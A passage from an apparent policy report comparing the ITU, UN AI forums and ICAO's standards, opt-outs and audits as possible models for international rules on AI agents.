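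### Why states keep the radio treaty

Radio signals don't stop at borders. If Portugal and Spain put transmitters on the same frequency near their border, people on both sides may receive neither. The Radio Regulations prevent this in four steps:

1. The World Radiocommunication Conference allocates each band of frequencies to one or more uses, such as broadcasting, aviation or mobile phones.
2. A national regulator assigns a frequency within the right band to a particular station. If the signal could disturb a neighbouring country, the regulator works out terms with that country first.
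3. The regulator notifies the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which checks the station against the treaty.
4. The Bureau enters the station in a master register. Other states must then take it into account and avoid interfering with it.

The choice of frequency is a coordination rule. Neither country gains by broadcasting on top of the other, so each wants to know which frequency the other has chosen. The rule on transmitter power is closer to a constraint, because each country could reach more listeners by raising its power. If both did, both would be worse off, as with the two developers whose agents hold five rooms. States mostly show restraint because the country that suffers can identify the source and raise its own power in reply. By Stein's test, the treaty's rule on power does not enforce itself, since the loss comes from the other side's response. Neighbours who expect to share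 a border forever still have good reason not to start such a contest.

Registration adds a second reason to comply. A state may depart from the allocations only if its station causes no harmful interference to stations that follow them and claims no protection from interference by those stations. This is a sensible way to handle dissent because a state can do something unusual where it does not disturb others, at its own risk.

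The ITU has also used its register to stop states from reserving satellite frequencies and orbits they do not need. For most of these rights, an earlier filing takes priority over a later one. In the late 1980s Tonga filed for 16 positions above the equator, far more than it could use. It ended up with a handful and rented some of them out. Other states filed for "paper satellites" that nobody intended to build. The treaty now cancels a filing if no satellite uses it within seven years. Since 2019, operators of large constellations have also had to launch 10 percent of their satellites within two years after that deadline, half within five and all within seven, or have their entry in the register reduced to match what they have launched.

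An orbital filing, like a hold on a hotel room, costs little and keeps others out. The ITU can make filings expire because a filing has value only if other operators respect it, and they do so because it is in the ITU's register. Hotels have no shared register, so an agent's hold on a room in Lisbon is valid whether or not anyone else knows about the other four holds.

### When interference is the purpose

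The radio treaty works much less well when a state wants to interfere with other countries' signals. The Radio Regulations Board has 12 members, approves the procedures for applying the treaty and considers appeals in disputes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The Board cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter.

In 2024 several European countries complained to the board about interference with their satellites. Measurements traced the source to Russia, and the board asked Russia to stop. Russia denied responsibility. Jamming of satellite navigation, which aircraft and ships depend on, was still common enough in June 2026 for EU governments to list it among their concerns. A state at war may value jamming more than the good reception it puts at risk, and it may already have prepared its forces to operate without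 the signals it blocks.

Iran has complained to the board about Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, because people had smuggled terminals into Iran, where the service had no licence. The board sided with Iran, since a satellite operator needs permission from the country where its terminals transmit. It pressed the United States and Norway, which had registered the satellites, to have the terminals disabled, but many kept working. International law supported Iran, but the United States and Norway had little wish to enforce it. The same could easily happen with AI agents, which also act in one country while the company that runs them is based in another.

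Harm from agents is also less reciprocal than radio interference. A country that lets its broadcasters drown out a neighbour's will probably lose some of its own broadcasts. But if its developers' agents tie up hotel rooms in Lisbon, its own hotels may be unaffected, especially if it is home to most of the developers and few of the hotels.

### The treaty that split in Dubai

The International Telecommunication Regulations constrain states much less. Governments agreed on them in Melbourne in 1988, when most countries had one state telephone company, and the short text mainly covered how those companies would connect international calls and share the revenue. By 2012, private carriers arranged most of this by contract. Governments met in Dubai from 3 to 14 December that year to update the treaty.

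Russia and several allies proposed giving governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and numbers, which would have cut into ICANN's work. European telephone companies wanted the senders of internet traffic to pay for its delivery. Neither idea reached the final treaty, and four milder passages caused the split:

- An article under which states would try, individually and together, to keep international networks secure.
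- An article under which states "should endeavour to take necessary measures" against "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", meaning mostly spam.
- A sentence in the preamble that recognised every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services. Countries under American sanctions had an obvious interest in it.
- A resolution, attached to the treaty but not binding, that said "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance" and told the ITU's secretary-general to keep the organisation active in the field.

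The United States and its allies objected that a government cannot act against spam without looking at messages, so the article could excuse censorship. Supporters answered that the treaty's first article excluded the content of communications, and that "should endeavour" imposes only a weak obligation. The supporters had the better case on the wording. The opponents' stronger argument was that the article set a precedent, because once the internet was in a treaty that only governments could amend, with one vote each, the next conference could go further.

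The way the conference took decisions made matters worse. The ITU's leaders had promised to proceed by consensus. In the early hours of 13 December, the chairman asked delegations to raise their nameplates to gauge opinion on the internet resolution. He then declared it adopted, and when Spain asked whether this had been a vote, he said it had not. Unlike a hum at the IETF, this test of opinion ended the discussion. That evening Iran called a formal vote on the preamble, which passed 77 to 33 with eight abstentions, and the United States, Britain and others announced they would not sign.

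The next day 89 states signed the new treaty and 55 did not. The signatories included Russia, China, Brazil, South Korea and much of Africa and the Middle East. The United States, Japan, India and nearly all of Europe did not sign. The new treaty took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted it. The 1988 treaty still governs relations among the other states, and between them and the states that accepted the new one.

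Very little changed when states refused the Dubai treaty. Calls went through and internet traffic flowed as before because carriers relied on their contracts with each other, so those states lost nothing their companies needed. A state that left the Radio Regulations, however, would lose the protection of the register for its satellites, ships and aircraft. Whether states joined a treaty for AI agents would also depend on what they lost by refusing, and a country with large developers of its own would probably lose little.

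The split of 2012 has lasted 14 years, and ITU members have argued throughout about whether to try again. A group of experts from member states reviewed the 1988 and 2012 texts but reached no consensus on how to proceed, according to *Informes Internacionales Enero 2026* (2026), a report by Paraguay's telecommunications regulator, CONATEL.

### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese mobile operators and a research institute under China's industry ministry asked an ITU advisory group to start work on New IP, a replacement for the TCP/IP protocols that carry internet traffic. They argued that TCP/IP could not guarantee delivery of data within a fixed time, which remote surgery and factory machines might need, and that it was a poor fit for networks that mix satellites with ground links. New IP would also have built security into the network.

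The security features drew the most criticism. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2020 that a presentation of the design included a command that would let a central point in the network cut off traffic to or from an address. Huawei said it was only trying to meet technical needs and that the work was open to everyone. The command could stop a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a website, but a government could also use it to silence a dissident.

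The IETF replied to the ITU that month. It was already extending the existing protocols and saw no evidence that this approach could not meet these needs. It also warned that a parallel design would produce networks that could not communicate with each other. European governments and network operators also opposed the plan. The ITU never agreed to develop New IP, though supporters of the proposal brought back parts of it under other names.

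The IETF had a stake in opposing New IP, which would have moved its central task to another body, but its technical argument was sound. Like OSI, New IP was a complete design that few people had built or used. The choice of venue also mattered, because in the IETF Huawei's engineers would have had to answer every objection from other engineers, while in the ITU the Chinese government could help find allies among other governments. Developers of agents may choose a venue for similar reasons when one body rejects their proposal and another seems more likely to accept it.

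### Doha, November 2026

The ITU's highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years, sets the organisation's plans and budget, and elects its leaders. The 2026 conference ran from 9 to 27 November in Doha. According to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), member states make the decisions, while companies, engineers and campaign groups attend as observers. Observers cannot vote and have few chances to speak in the main meetings, but they can join smaller drafting meetings and lobby delegations in the corridors. The ITU's working group on internet policy is similar in that ITU rules limit it to member states, which consult everyone else.

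The ITU already had a mandate on AI before Doha, through a first resolution its members adopted in Bucharest in 2022. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* groups the resulting work under solutions, skills, and standards and policy. Some members wanted the ITU to do more. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional body, has a draft resolution on standards for AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications, led by a contact at China Telecom with help from others in India, Malaysia and Iran (APT, *New Res (AI)*). The EU's governments agreed in June to support ITU work on AI only "within its mandate", according to the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026).

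ITU members reached a modest agreement on AI in Doha. According to the ITU's account, carried by IT-Online, they will promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and best practices that make communications networks more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. This is a programme of work for the ITU's staff and study groups. It places no duty on companies that develop or run AI agents, and any standards that come out of it will be voluntary Recommendations.

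The exact wording of the Doha decisions is not public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, but that the ITU restricted the provisional text to authorised users. A small hotel owner can read every draft of an IETF standard while the group debates it, but could not read the Doha decisions on the day governments signed them.

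The Doha conference also reopened the argument from Dubai. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* describes how, two days before the conference, a group of African states proposed changing the procedure for reviewing the telecommunication treaty. Other proposals would have restarted negotiations or ended the review altogether. The EU opposed any new treaty conference. So did the Internet Society, which feared another split and also opposed proposals to give the ITU a larger role in internet architecture, addresses and the terms on which networks exchange traffic. The Internet Society is the IETF's legal home, so it was defending its own community's role as well as a principle.

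The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how governments settled any of this. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, lists a standards assembly in Samarkand in 2028 and the next Plenipotentiary Conference in India in 2030, with no treaty conference between them. So governments probably declined to call one, although they may have continued the review in some form.

The Radio Regulations will change sooner, at the next World Radiocommunication Conference, which the ITU (2026) expects to hold at the end of 2027. Governments also disagree over frequencies, but they continue to sign agreements on them.

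### UN forums that discuss and do not legislate

Outside the ITU, the UN has several forums where governments and others discuss the internet and AI, but none can make binding rules.

| Forum | Who may speak | Who decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Summit on the Information Society and its reviews | Governments negotiate; others contribute statements and comments | Governments | Declarations and General Assembly resolutions |
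| Internet Governance Forum | Anyone who registers | Nobody; a UN-appointed advisory group plans the programme | Discussion and summaries |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, each in a personal capacity | The experts write the report; the General Assembly appoints them | A yearly assessment without policy prescriptions |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and other stakeholders | Nobody; co-chairs from two states run it | A summary by the co-chairs |

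At the World Summit, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, the governments that objected to American control of domain names failed to end it. Both sides could claim they had conceded nothing in the resulting compromise, which created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting where anyone could raise any issue about the internet but nobody could vote on it.

For two decades the IGF depended on the General Assembly to renew its mandate. A review that ended in December 2025 made it permanent and reaffirmed the multistakeholder model, writes Carl Gahnberg of the Internet Society in *From Commitments to Practice*, though he adds that these commitments are only the beginning. The IGF still cannot adopt rules or settle disputes. Its next meeting is in Nairobi in mid-December 2026, according to ICANN's *Geopolitical, Legislative, and Regulatory Developments Update* (2026).

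The General Assembly set up the two AI bodies in a single resolution on 26 August 2025 and confined both to non-military uses of AI. The scientific panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. However, governments approve the main summaries of climate reports line by line, whereas the AI panel's 40 members write their assessments themselves. The UN secretary-general picked them from an open call for candidates, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat told the Assembly that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate.

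The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its second is due in New York in 2027. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from Romania's telecommunications regulator ANCOM, describes it as a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions. Outsiders were invited to take part by filling in an online form. A representative of hotel owners could attend and describe how booking agents affect small hotels. The co-chairs might include a sentence about this in their summary, but developers would not be required to read it.

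Such forums can still influence rules indirectly. Although the climate panel cannot limit anyone's emissions, governments base climate treaty negotiations on its findings. An AI panel could help by establishing how often agents harm third parties, which is mostly guesswork now. But governments have not started a treaty process for AI that could use those findings.

### Washington's objection

The American government opposes such a process in principle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He thought countries should adopt AI under their own laws, and that international bureaucracy would slow adoption.

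The administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, lists the UN, the ITU and even ICANN among the bodies that have proposed AI frameworks. It criticises some of these efforts for favouring burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and says Chinese companies influenced other efforts in order to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The worry about Chinese influence is easy to understand given New IP, although ITU members eventually rejected that proposal.

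The United States accepts intergovernmental rules in some fields. In Doha, governments re-elected the ITU's American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. They also elected the United States to the ITU's Council and another American, Jennifer Warren, to its Radio Regulations Board. American satellite companies need the radio treaty, but the US government sees little to gain from a treaty on AI, an industry that American companies already lead without one.

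Refusing global rules does not free those companies from foreign rules, however. European privacy law changed ICANN's contracts without a treaty, and the EU's AI Act applies to American developers that sell in the EU. Without a common rulebook, a developer has to follow whichever national laws apply to it, and these may conflict. American companies might eventually make this argument to their own government.

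### The case for UN rules

Governments that want a larger UN role argue first that it would give more countries representation. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent international AI initiatives, including those of the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Seven states took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. Most of the 118 are developing countries, whose citizens will deal with agents and rules made by people in other countries. All 118 have an equal vote in the UN General Assembly.

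China makes this argument most actively. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China presents the plan as help for poorer countries, with shared technology and training as well as rules. China would also gain influence from hosting the organization, much as the United States did from having ICANN in California.

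The demand for equal representation is fair, and the figures support it, but it is less clear that giving governments votes would protect the people whom agents affect. Brazil and Peru spoke for the Amazon region at ICANN, and people who lived there complained that nobody had asked them. A government may also want weaker limits on agents at home, or want agents to report on their users. Supporters of UN rules agree that they want a say, but not necessarily on what the rules should be. In Dubai, a fairly mild text quickly divided governments once they suspected each other's motives.

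### What governments have agreed instead

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls, use an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, September 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). A few days later he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

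The accord has practical advantages over a treaty. It took effect at once, and it covers several of the companies whose models run the most capable agents. An auditor with real access could learn things that outsiders cannot see now, including what an agent did in systems its user did not own. But a company that dropped out would face only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. No other government and no Chinese developer signed it. The promises also concern how a company supervises its own systems, so they give the hotel in Lisbon no right to information or redress.

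Four days earlier, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government had announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) and *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026).

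The two governments can order most of the leading developers to do things, which the UN cannot. If they agreed on a limit for agents, each could write it into its own law, and the limit would cover most of the world's agents without a treaty conference. So far they have agreed to talk and to report incidents. They are each other's main rivals in AI, so each will want proof that the other is keeping to any limit, but the dialogue includes no inspections. Portugal, where the hotel is, has no seat in the dialogue.

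## ICAO: aviation standards, opt-outs and audits

Civil aviation has inspections, which the American and Chinese talks on AI lack. ICAO has 193 member states, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Portugal. It writes safety rules for international flights and audits the governments that enforce them. ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an aircraft. Its rules have force because an international flight has to land in another country, and that country can refuse to let it in.

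### From a draft to a standard

Governments signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually called the Chicago Convention, on 7 December 1944. Under Article 1, each state has complete sovereignty over its airspace, and under Article 6, no airline may run scheduled flights into a state without that state's permission. The treaty does not cover military, customs or police aircraft.

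Article 37 lists the subjects on which ICAO writes rules, including air traffic control, pilots' licences, the airworthiness of aircraft and accident investigation. A general clause at the end covers other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency, so ICAO could later add subjects not listed in 1944, such as protection against hijackers.

Panels of specialists from governments and industry usually write the first draft of a standard or recommended practice. The Air Navigation Commission, made up of aviation experts nominated by states and appointed by ICAO's Council, reviews the draft and asks governments for comments. Under Article 54, the Council then adopts the text as Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) and publishes it in an annex to the treaty. States must follow a standard unless they give notice that they will not, while a recommended practice is only advice.

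Every three years, ICAO's full membership elects the states that sit on its Council. Some seats go to the states most important to air transport, and others ensure that every region is represented. Article 90 requires two-thirds of the Council to vote for a standard. That meant 24 votes when the Council had 36 members, and RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026) reported on a further enlargement in November 2026. ICAO then sends the standard to every member state, and it takes effect on a set date unless a majority of members (97 of 193) has objected by then.

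A state that does nothing accepts an ICAO standard by default. When the ITU's members split over a new treaty in Dubai in 2012, 55 states avoided being bound by it by not signing. Under ICAO's procedure, those 55 would have been too few to block it, and each would have had to opt out in writing.

### Opting out, and who forgets to

Article 38 lets a state opt out of a standard if it cannot comply or prefers a different rule, but the state must notify ICAO of how its practice differs. If the standard is amended, the state has 60 days to give notice. The Council then tells every other state. No one has to approve the difference, and a stricter national rule also counts as one.

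European governments prepare some of these notices together because EU law governs much of their aviation. A European Commission (2020) proposal set out the differences to notify after the ICAO Council amended several annexes in one session.

States cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where Article 12 puts those rules in force. No state owns that airspace, so without a common rule, a Brazilian and a Moroccan crew meeting over the Atlantic might each follow their own country's law on who gives way. In their own airspace, states promise only to keep their rules as close to ICAO's as possible.

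The opt-out works only if states report their differences, and many do not. ICAO's auditors check whether each state has a working procedure for comparing its laws with the annexes, and they have often found none. According to ICAO, the Council amended 15 of the 19 annexes in a single session in 2024, and a small aviation authority may have nobody free to read them all. General audit scores also suggest under-reporting, though less directly. The average state satisfies about 70 percent of the auditors' questions, and states have probably not reported every gap behind the other 30 percent. An airline that finds no difference on file for a country therefore can't conclude that the country follows the standard.

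### Why Article 33 carries the force

Every aircraft that flies abroad needs a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registered it, and its pilots need licences from the same state. Without some agreement between states, an airline flying to 40 countries might have to satisfy 40 regulators about the same aircraft. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention therefore requires states to recognise each other's certificates and licences, provided that the issuing state's requirements were at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

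ICAO's standards have force mainly because other governments no longer have to accept a government's certificates if its requirements fall below the minimum. Its airlines can then lose access to foreign airports. Articles 39 and 40 apply the same idea to individual aircraft and pilots. If an aircraft failed an airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the failures, and the aircraft needs permission from each foreign state it enters.

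In 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious problems in how Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai carriers within months. ICAO publicly flagged the problem in June, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. The Thai government replaced its aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the flag in 2017. ICAO's role was limited to reporting the problems, and other governments imposed all the restrictions.

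Like the radio treaty's limits on power, this arrangement depends on how other states react, but in aviation they have more reason than usual to act. Governments often leave it to others to punish a state, because doing so usually has drawbacks for them. A government that turns away an unsafe airline, however, protects its own passengers and removes a competitor to its own airlines. The bigger risk in aviation is that a government will use safety as an excuse to protect its own carriers, and a common minimum standard makes that excuse harder to defend.

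China's civil aviation law contains almost the same condition, as *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out. The paper also describes how Britain stopped flights to and from Egypt's Sharm el Sheikh airport in 2015, after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai. Britain acted alone, but other governments could look at its decision and follow.

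### One standard, from a lost aircraft to a rule

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing in March 2014, and searchers did not know within thousands of kilometres where it had gone down. Airlines had no general duty to follow their own aircraft over the ocean. ICAO's response took more than four years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2014 | MH370 disappears with 239 people on board |
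| February 2015 | A safety conference of ICAO's members supports tracking every 15 minutes |
| November 2015 | The Council adopts the standard as Amendment 39 to Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft |
| March 2016 | The standard takes effect, since no majority has objected |
| 8 November 2018 | The standard becomes applicable, so states must have it in their own rules |

The new standard requires airlines to track large aircraft at least every 15 minutes where air traffic control receives their position less often than that. OPSGROUP's *Can you track your aircraft every 15 minutes* gives the threshold as 45,500 kilograms and more than 19 seats. AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015) gives a lower threshold of about 27,000 kilograms, which matches the recommended practice in the same amendment.

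The 32 months between the last two dates gave governments time to change their laws and airlines time to buy equipment. Few needed the full period, and Aviation Today (2018) reported that most major airlines could already meet the standard by the deadline. This helps to explain why the standard faced so little resistance.

A related standard, which requires new large aircraft to transmit their position automatically when in distress, was harder to implement. ICAO originally meant it to apply from 2021, but manufacturers needed new equipment. In July 2022, as ICAO told its members in a letter, the Council moved the date to 1 January 2025, nearly eleven years after MH370 disappeared.

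ICAO has also written rules for aircraft without a pilot on board. Article 8 of the 1944 treaty already required a pilotless aircraft to have special authorisation from each state it flies over. About 15 panels and expert groups helped draft a new part of Annex 6 for large remotely piloted aircraft, with eight rounds of coordination, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. The Council adopted the new part on 18 March 2024, and it became applicable on 26 November 2026. A person still flies the aircraft from the ground, and the operator needs a certificate from its own state, so a government is still responsible for the aircraft.

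### What the auditors check

ICAO audits governments, not airlines, through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. The programme became compulsory in 1999, after years in which nobody checked whether states did what they had agreed to. Auditors work through a standard list of questions in eight areas: legislation, organisation, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. Deneys' *South Africa 8th globally civil aviation safety* explains that a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

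The average audit score was 69 percent in 2025, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* in ICAO's publication Uniting Aviation. The trade site Aviacionaldia gives a more exact 69.8 percent. The weakest points were fixing safety problems that inspectors had already found, keeping enough qualified staff, and inspecting continuously. In ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*, the average for accident investigation was only 56 percent.

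Individual states can improve quickly, however. African Pilot (2026) reported that Nigeria's score rose from 70.23 percent to 91.45 percent in April 2026. Its score on aerodromes, where a 2023 audit had found 53 unsatisfactory answers, rose from 57.5 percent to a preliminary 95.16 percent. Some of such a rapid gain is probably paperwork, such as passing a missing regulation or writing a manual, but regulators need both.

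Anyone can look up a state's audit scores on ICAO's website. When auditors find that a government cannot properly supervise its airlines, airports or air traffic control, ICAO also publishes a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* warns that such a concern does not necessarily mean any particular airline is unsafe.

ICAO also helps states pass its audits. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and ICAO withdrew its safety concern. Such help probably makes poor states more willing to let auditors in, since a bad result brings training as well as restrictions.

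### The American and European lists

Two of the largest aviation markets, including the United States, do not rely on ICAO's audits alone. The FAA does its own checks of foreign regulators against ICAO standards, and it can bar a country's airlines if the regulator falls short, as Trager and colleagues describe. In practice, it usually lets those airlines keep their existing service but not expand it. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the agency restored the country's rating in September 2023.

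The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single carrier or every carrier that a particular state has certified, and the list includes well over 100 airlines. Banning all of a country's carriers punishes well-run airlines along with bad ones, but it gives the well-run ones a reason to lobby their government for a better regulator.

### Whether audits make flying safer

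ICAO's report on the 2022–2024 audits analyses the programme's effect on safety, but ICAO is a poor judge of its own programme. An independent test would be difficult. Fatal accidents are so rare that one crash can transform a small country's record. Rich states tend to have both high audit scores and safe airlines, so a correlation between the two might only reflect wealth. Flying was also getting safer before the audits began in 1999, through better engines, cockpit warning systems and training.

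There is better evidence that audits change what governments do than that they prevent accidents. Thailand rebuilt its regulator after a bad audit, and Mexico changed its aviation law to recover its US safety rating. More and better inspectors probably prevent some accidents, though nobody can say how many.

### A forced landing in Minsk

On 23 May 2021 Belarusian air traffic controllers told the crew of Ryanair flight 4978, bound from Athens to Vilnius, that there was a bomb on board and recommended landing in Minsk. A Belarusian fighter jet also took off. After the plane landed in Minsk, police found no bomb and arrested two passengers, the opposition journalist Raman Pratasevich and his girlfriend.

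Under Article 4 of the Chicago Convention, states promise not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the treaty's aims. After Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk over a bomb threat in May 2021, the European Union closed its airspace and airports to Belarusian airlines within two weeks, before ICAO had decided whether Belarus had broken this promise. ICAO's investigators reported in January 2022 that the threat was deliberately false but could not say who was behind it. After they obtained more evidence, the Council blamed the Belarusian government and condemned it in July 2022, 14 months after the flight.

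Taking longer allowed ICAO to base its finding on evidence that other states could examine. But by the time it reported, the punishment had been in place for more than a year. Belarus's airline, Belavia, had lost its western European routes, while the officials who wanted the arrest had already got it.

### Leased aircraft in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying about 500 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. Most were registered in Bermuda or Ireland. European sanctions required the owners to end the leases, and the two registries suspended the aircraft's certificates of airworthiness. In March Russia passed a law that let its airlines put these aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them.

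Under Article 18, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states at once, and the original registries had not released these aircraft. In April the European Union added 21 Russian airlines to its banned list, on the ground that Russia was letting them fly without valid certificates. ICAO published a significant safety concern about Russia, and its Council called on Russia to stop.

Russia kept the aircraft. Most could no longer safely fly to countries that might seize them for their owners, but they could still serve Russia's large domestic market. Article 33 gives other states power only over international flights, so a government prepared to give up foreign routes, as Russia already had to under sanctions, has little left to lose by breaking the rules.

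Russia lost influence in ICAO. The organization's members voted it off the Council in 2022 and rejected its candidacy again in 2025. Russia did not stand for election in November 2026, and Ukraine's foreign ministry presented this as a success for efforts to isolate Moscow, according to UNN's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026).

### Flight MH17

A missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, two of them Russians, and found that the missile system had come from Russia. By then, Australia and the Netherlands had taken Russia to ICAO's Council under Article 84, which lets the Council decide disputes about the treaty. They relied on Article 3 bis, which forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States added that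 article after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024, according to Kommersant's *МИД России*. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken its obligations. ICAO says this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. On 30 June the Council called on Russia to negotiate reparations with the two countries.

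Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025 and filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. The Netherlands and Australia answer next, and hearings follow. A Russian official quoted in RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) expects the hearings to take a long time. Until the court rules, Russia has no duty to negotiate, because Article 86 suspends a Council decision of this kind during an appeal.

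TASS reports Russia's complaint that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges. This is true and a real weakness in the procedure. Article 53 stops the parties to a dispute from voting, but their allies and rivals still can. The appeal partly makes up for this because the court's judges do not represent governments. Russia's further claim that Ukrainian forces shot the aircraft down is much weaker, since the Dutch court had examined the evidence and rejected that claim.

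Even a final ruling against Russia would have little direct effect. Under Article 88, a state in default loses its votes in ICAO's Assembly and Council, but Russia no longer has a seat on the Council. Article 87 sets a harsher penalty, obliging every state to close its airspace to an airline that defies a final decision, but the MH17 case is not against an airline. For the families, the main value of the case is a formal finding of responsibility and a stronger claim to compensation.

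### European carbon charges

In 2012 the European Union began requiring airlines to hold emission permits for every flight to or from its airports, including the parts over other countries and the sea. US airlines had sued, citing among other things Article 15 of the Chicago Convention, which forbids charges solely for the right to enter, leave or cross a state's territory. The EU's Court of Justice rejected their case in December 2011. It held that the EU itself was not a party to the Convention, and that the scheme applied to aircraft only because they used European airports.

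China told its airlines not to take part in the scheme without permission, India also objected, and in November 2012 the US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. That same month the EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents.

In 2016, ICAO's members agreed on a weaker global scheme, in which airlines cover the growth of their emissions above a baseline by buying offsets, which are credits for emission cuts elsewhere. Participation is voluntary until 2027. The EU has kept its own scheme for flights within Europe. It made the exemption for longer flights temporary and planned to review ICAO's scheme in 2026.

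The European safety list has not caused a comparable revolt, though it also keeps foreign airlines out. It enforces standards that the affected states had already accepted in ICAO, whereas the carbon scheme enforced a European rule, cost every foreign airline money and charged for fuel burned over other countries. Control of its airports gave the EU leverage in both cases, but in the carbon dispute other governments could also withhold access to their markets.

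### Certifying a country's AI rules

In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed regulating civilian AI on the aviation model. Their group of 12 included academics and two Microsoft employees. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions that had adopted adequate AI rules and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies.

States in the scheme would enforce it through trade. They would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to it. A country would then need a certificate to sell AI abroad, much as it needs a competent aviation regulator for its airlines to fly abroad.

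Each state would license models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which the paper suggested should be 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. It would also license the companies that train these models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A small state without its own experts could ask the new organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.

Article 33 allows a state to reject substandard certificates but does not require it to. The stronger version of Trager and colleagues' plan would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. States would then have to cooperate to exempt a violator, whereas under most treaties they have to cooperate to punish one. The paper argues that a similar requirement has worked in parts of shipping regulation, and it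 cites a 2022 study which found that treaties tied to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. If a state with a large market left, others might follow, and the compulsory version could become the voluntary one. The great powers' interests are also more closely aligned in aviation than in AI. All of them want aircraft to land safely, but one of them might use AI inspections to learn a rival's secrets. The plan therefore lets governments inspect their own leading developers. This protects the secrets but makes the arrangement less trustworthy, because each government would be inspecting companies it wants to see win.

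The proposal also depends on border officials being able to tell where the AI in a product came from. Software is harder to trace than an airliner, which has its registration painted on the outside and must land at a known place, and Trager and colleagues concede that export controls would have to develop further to handle it. In 2026, a car or a spreadsheet may contain code from several models, so a ban on any product with uncertified AI in its supply chain would either cover a large part of world trade or go mostly unenforced. A ban only on uncertified models and access to them would be easier to enforce.

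Later papers on aviation as a model disagree about how much of it carries over, though they don't address the certification plan itself:

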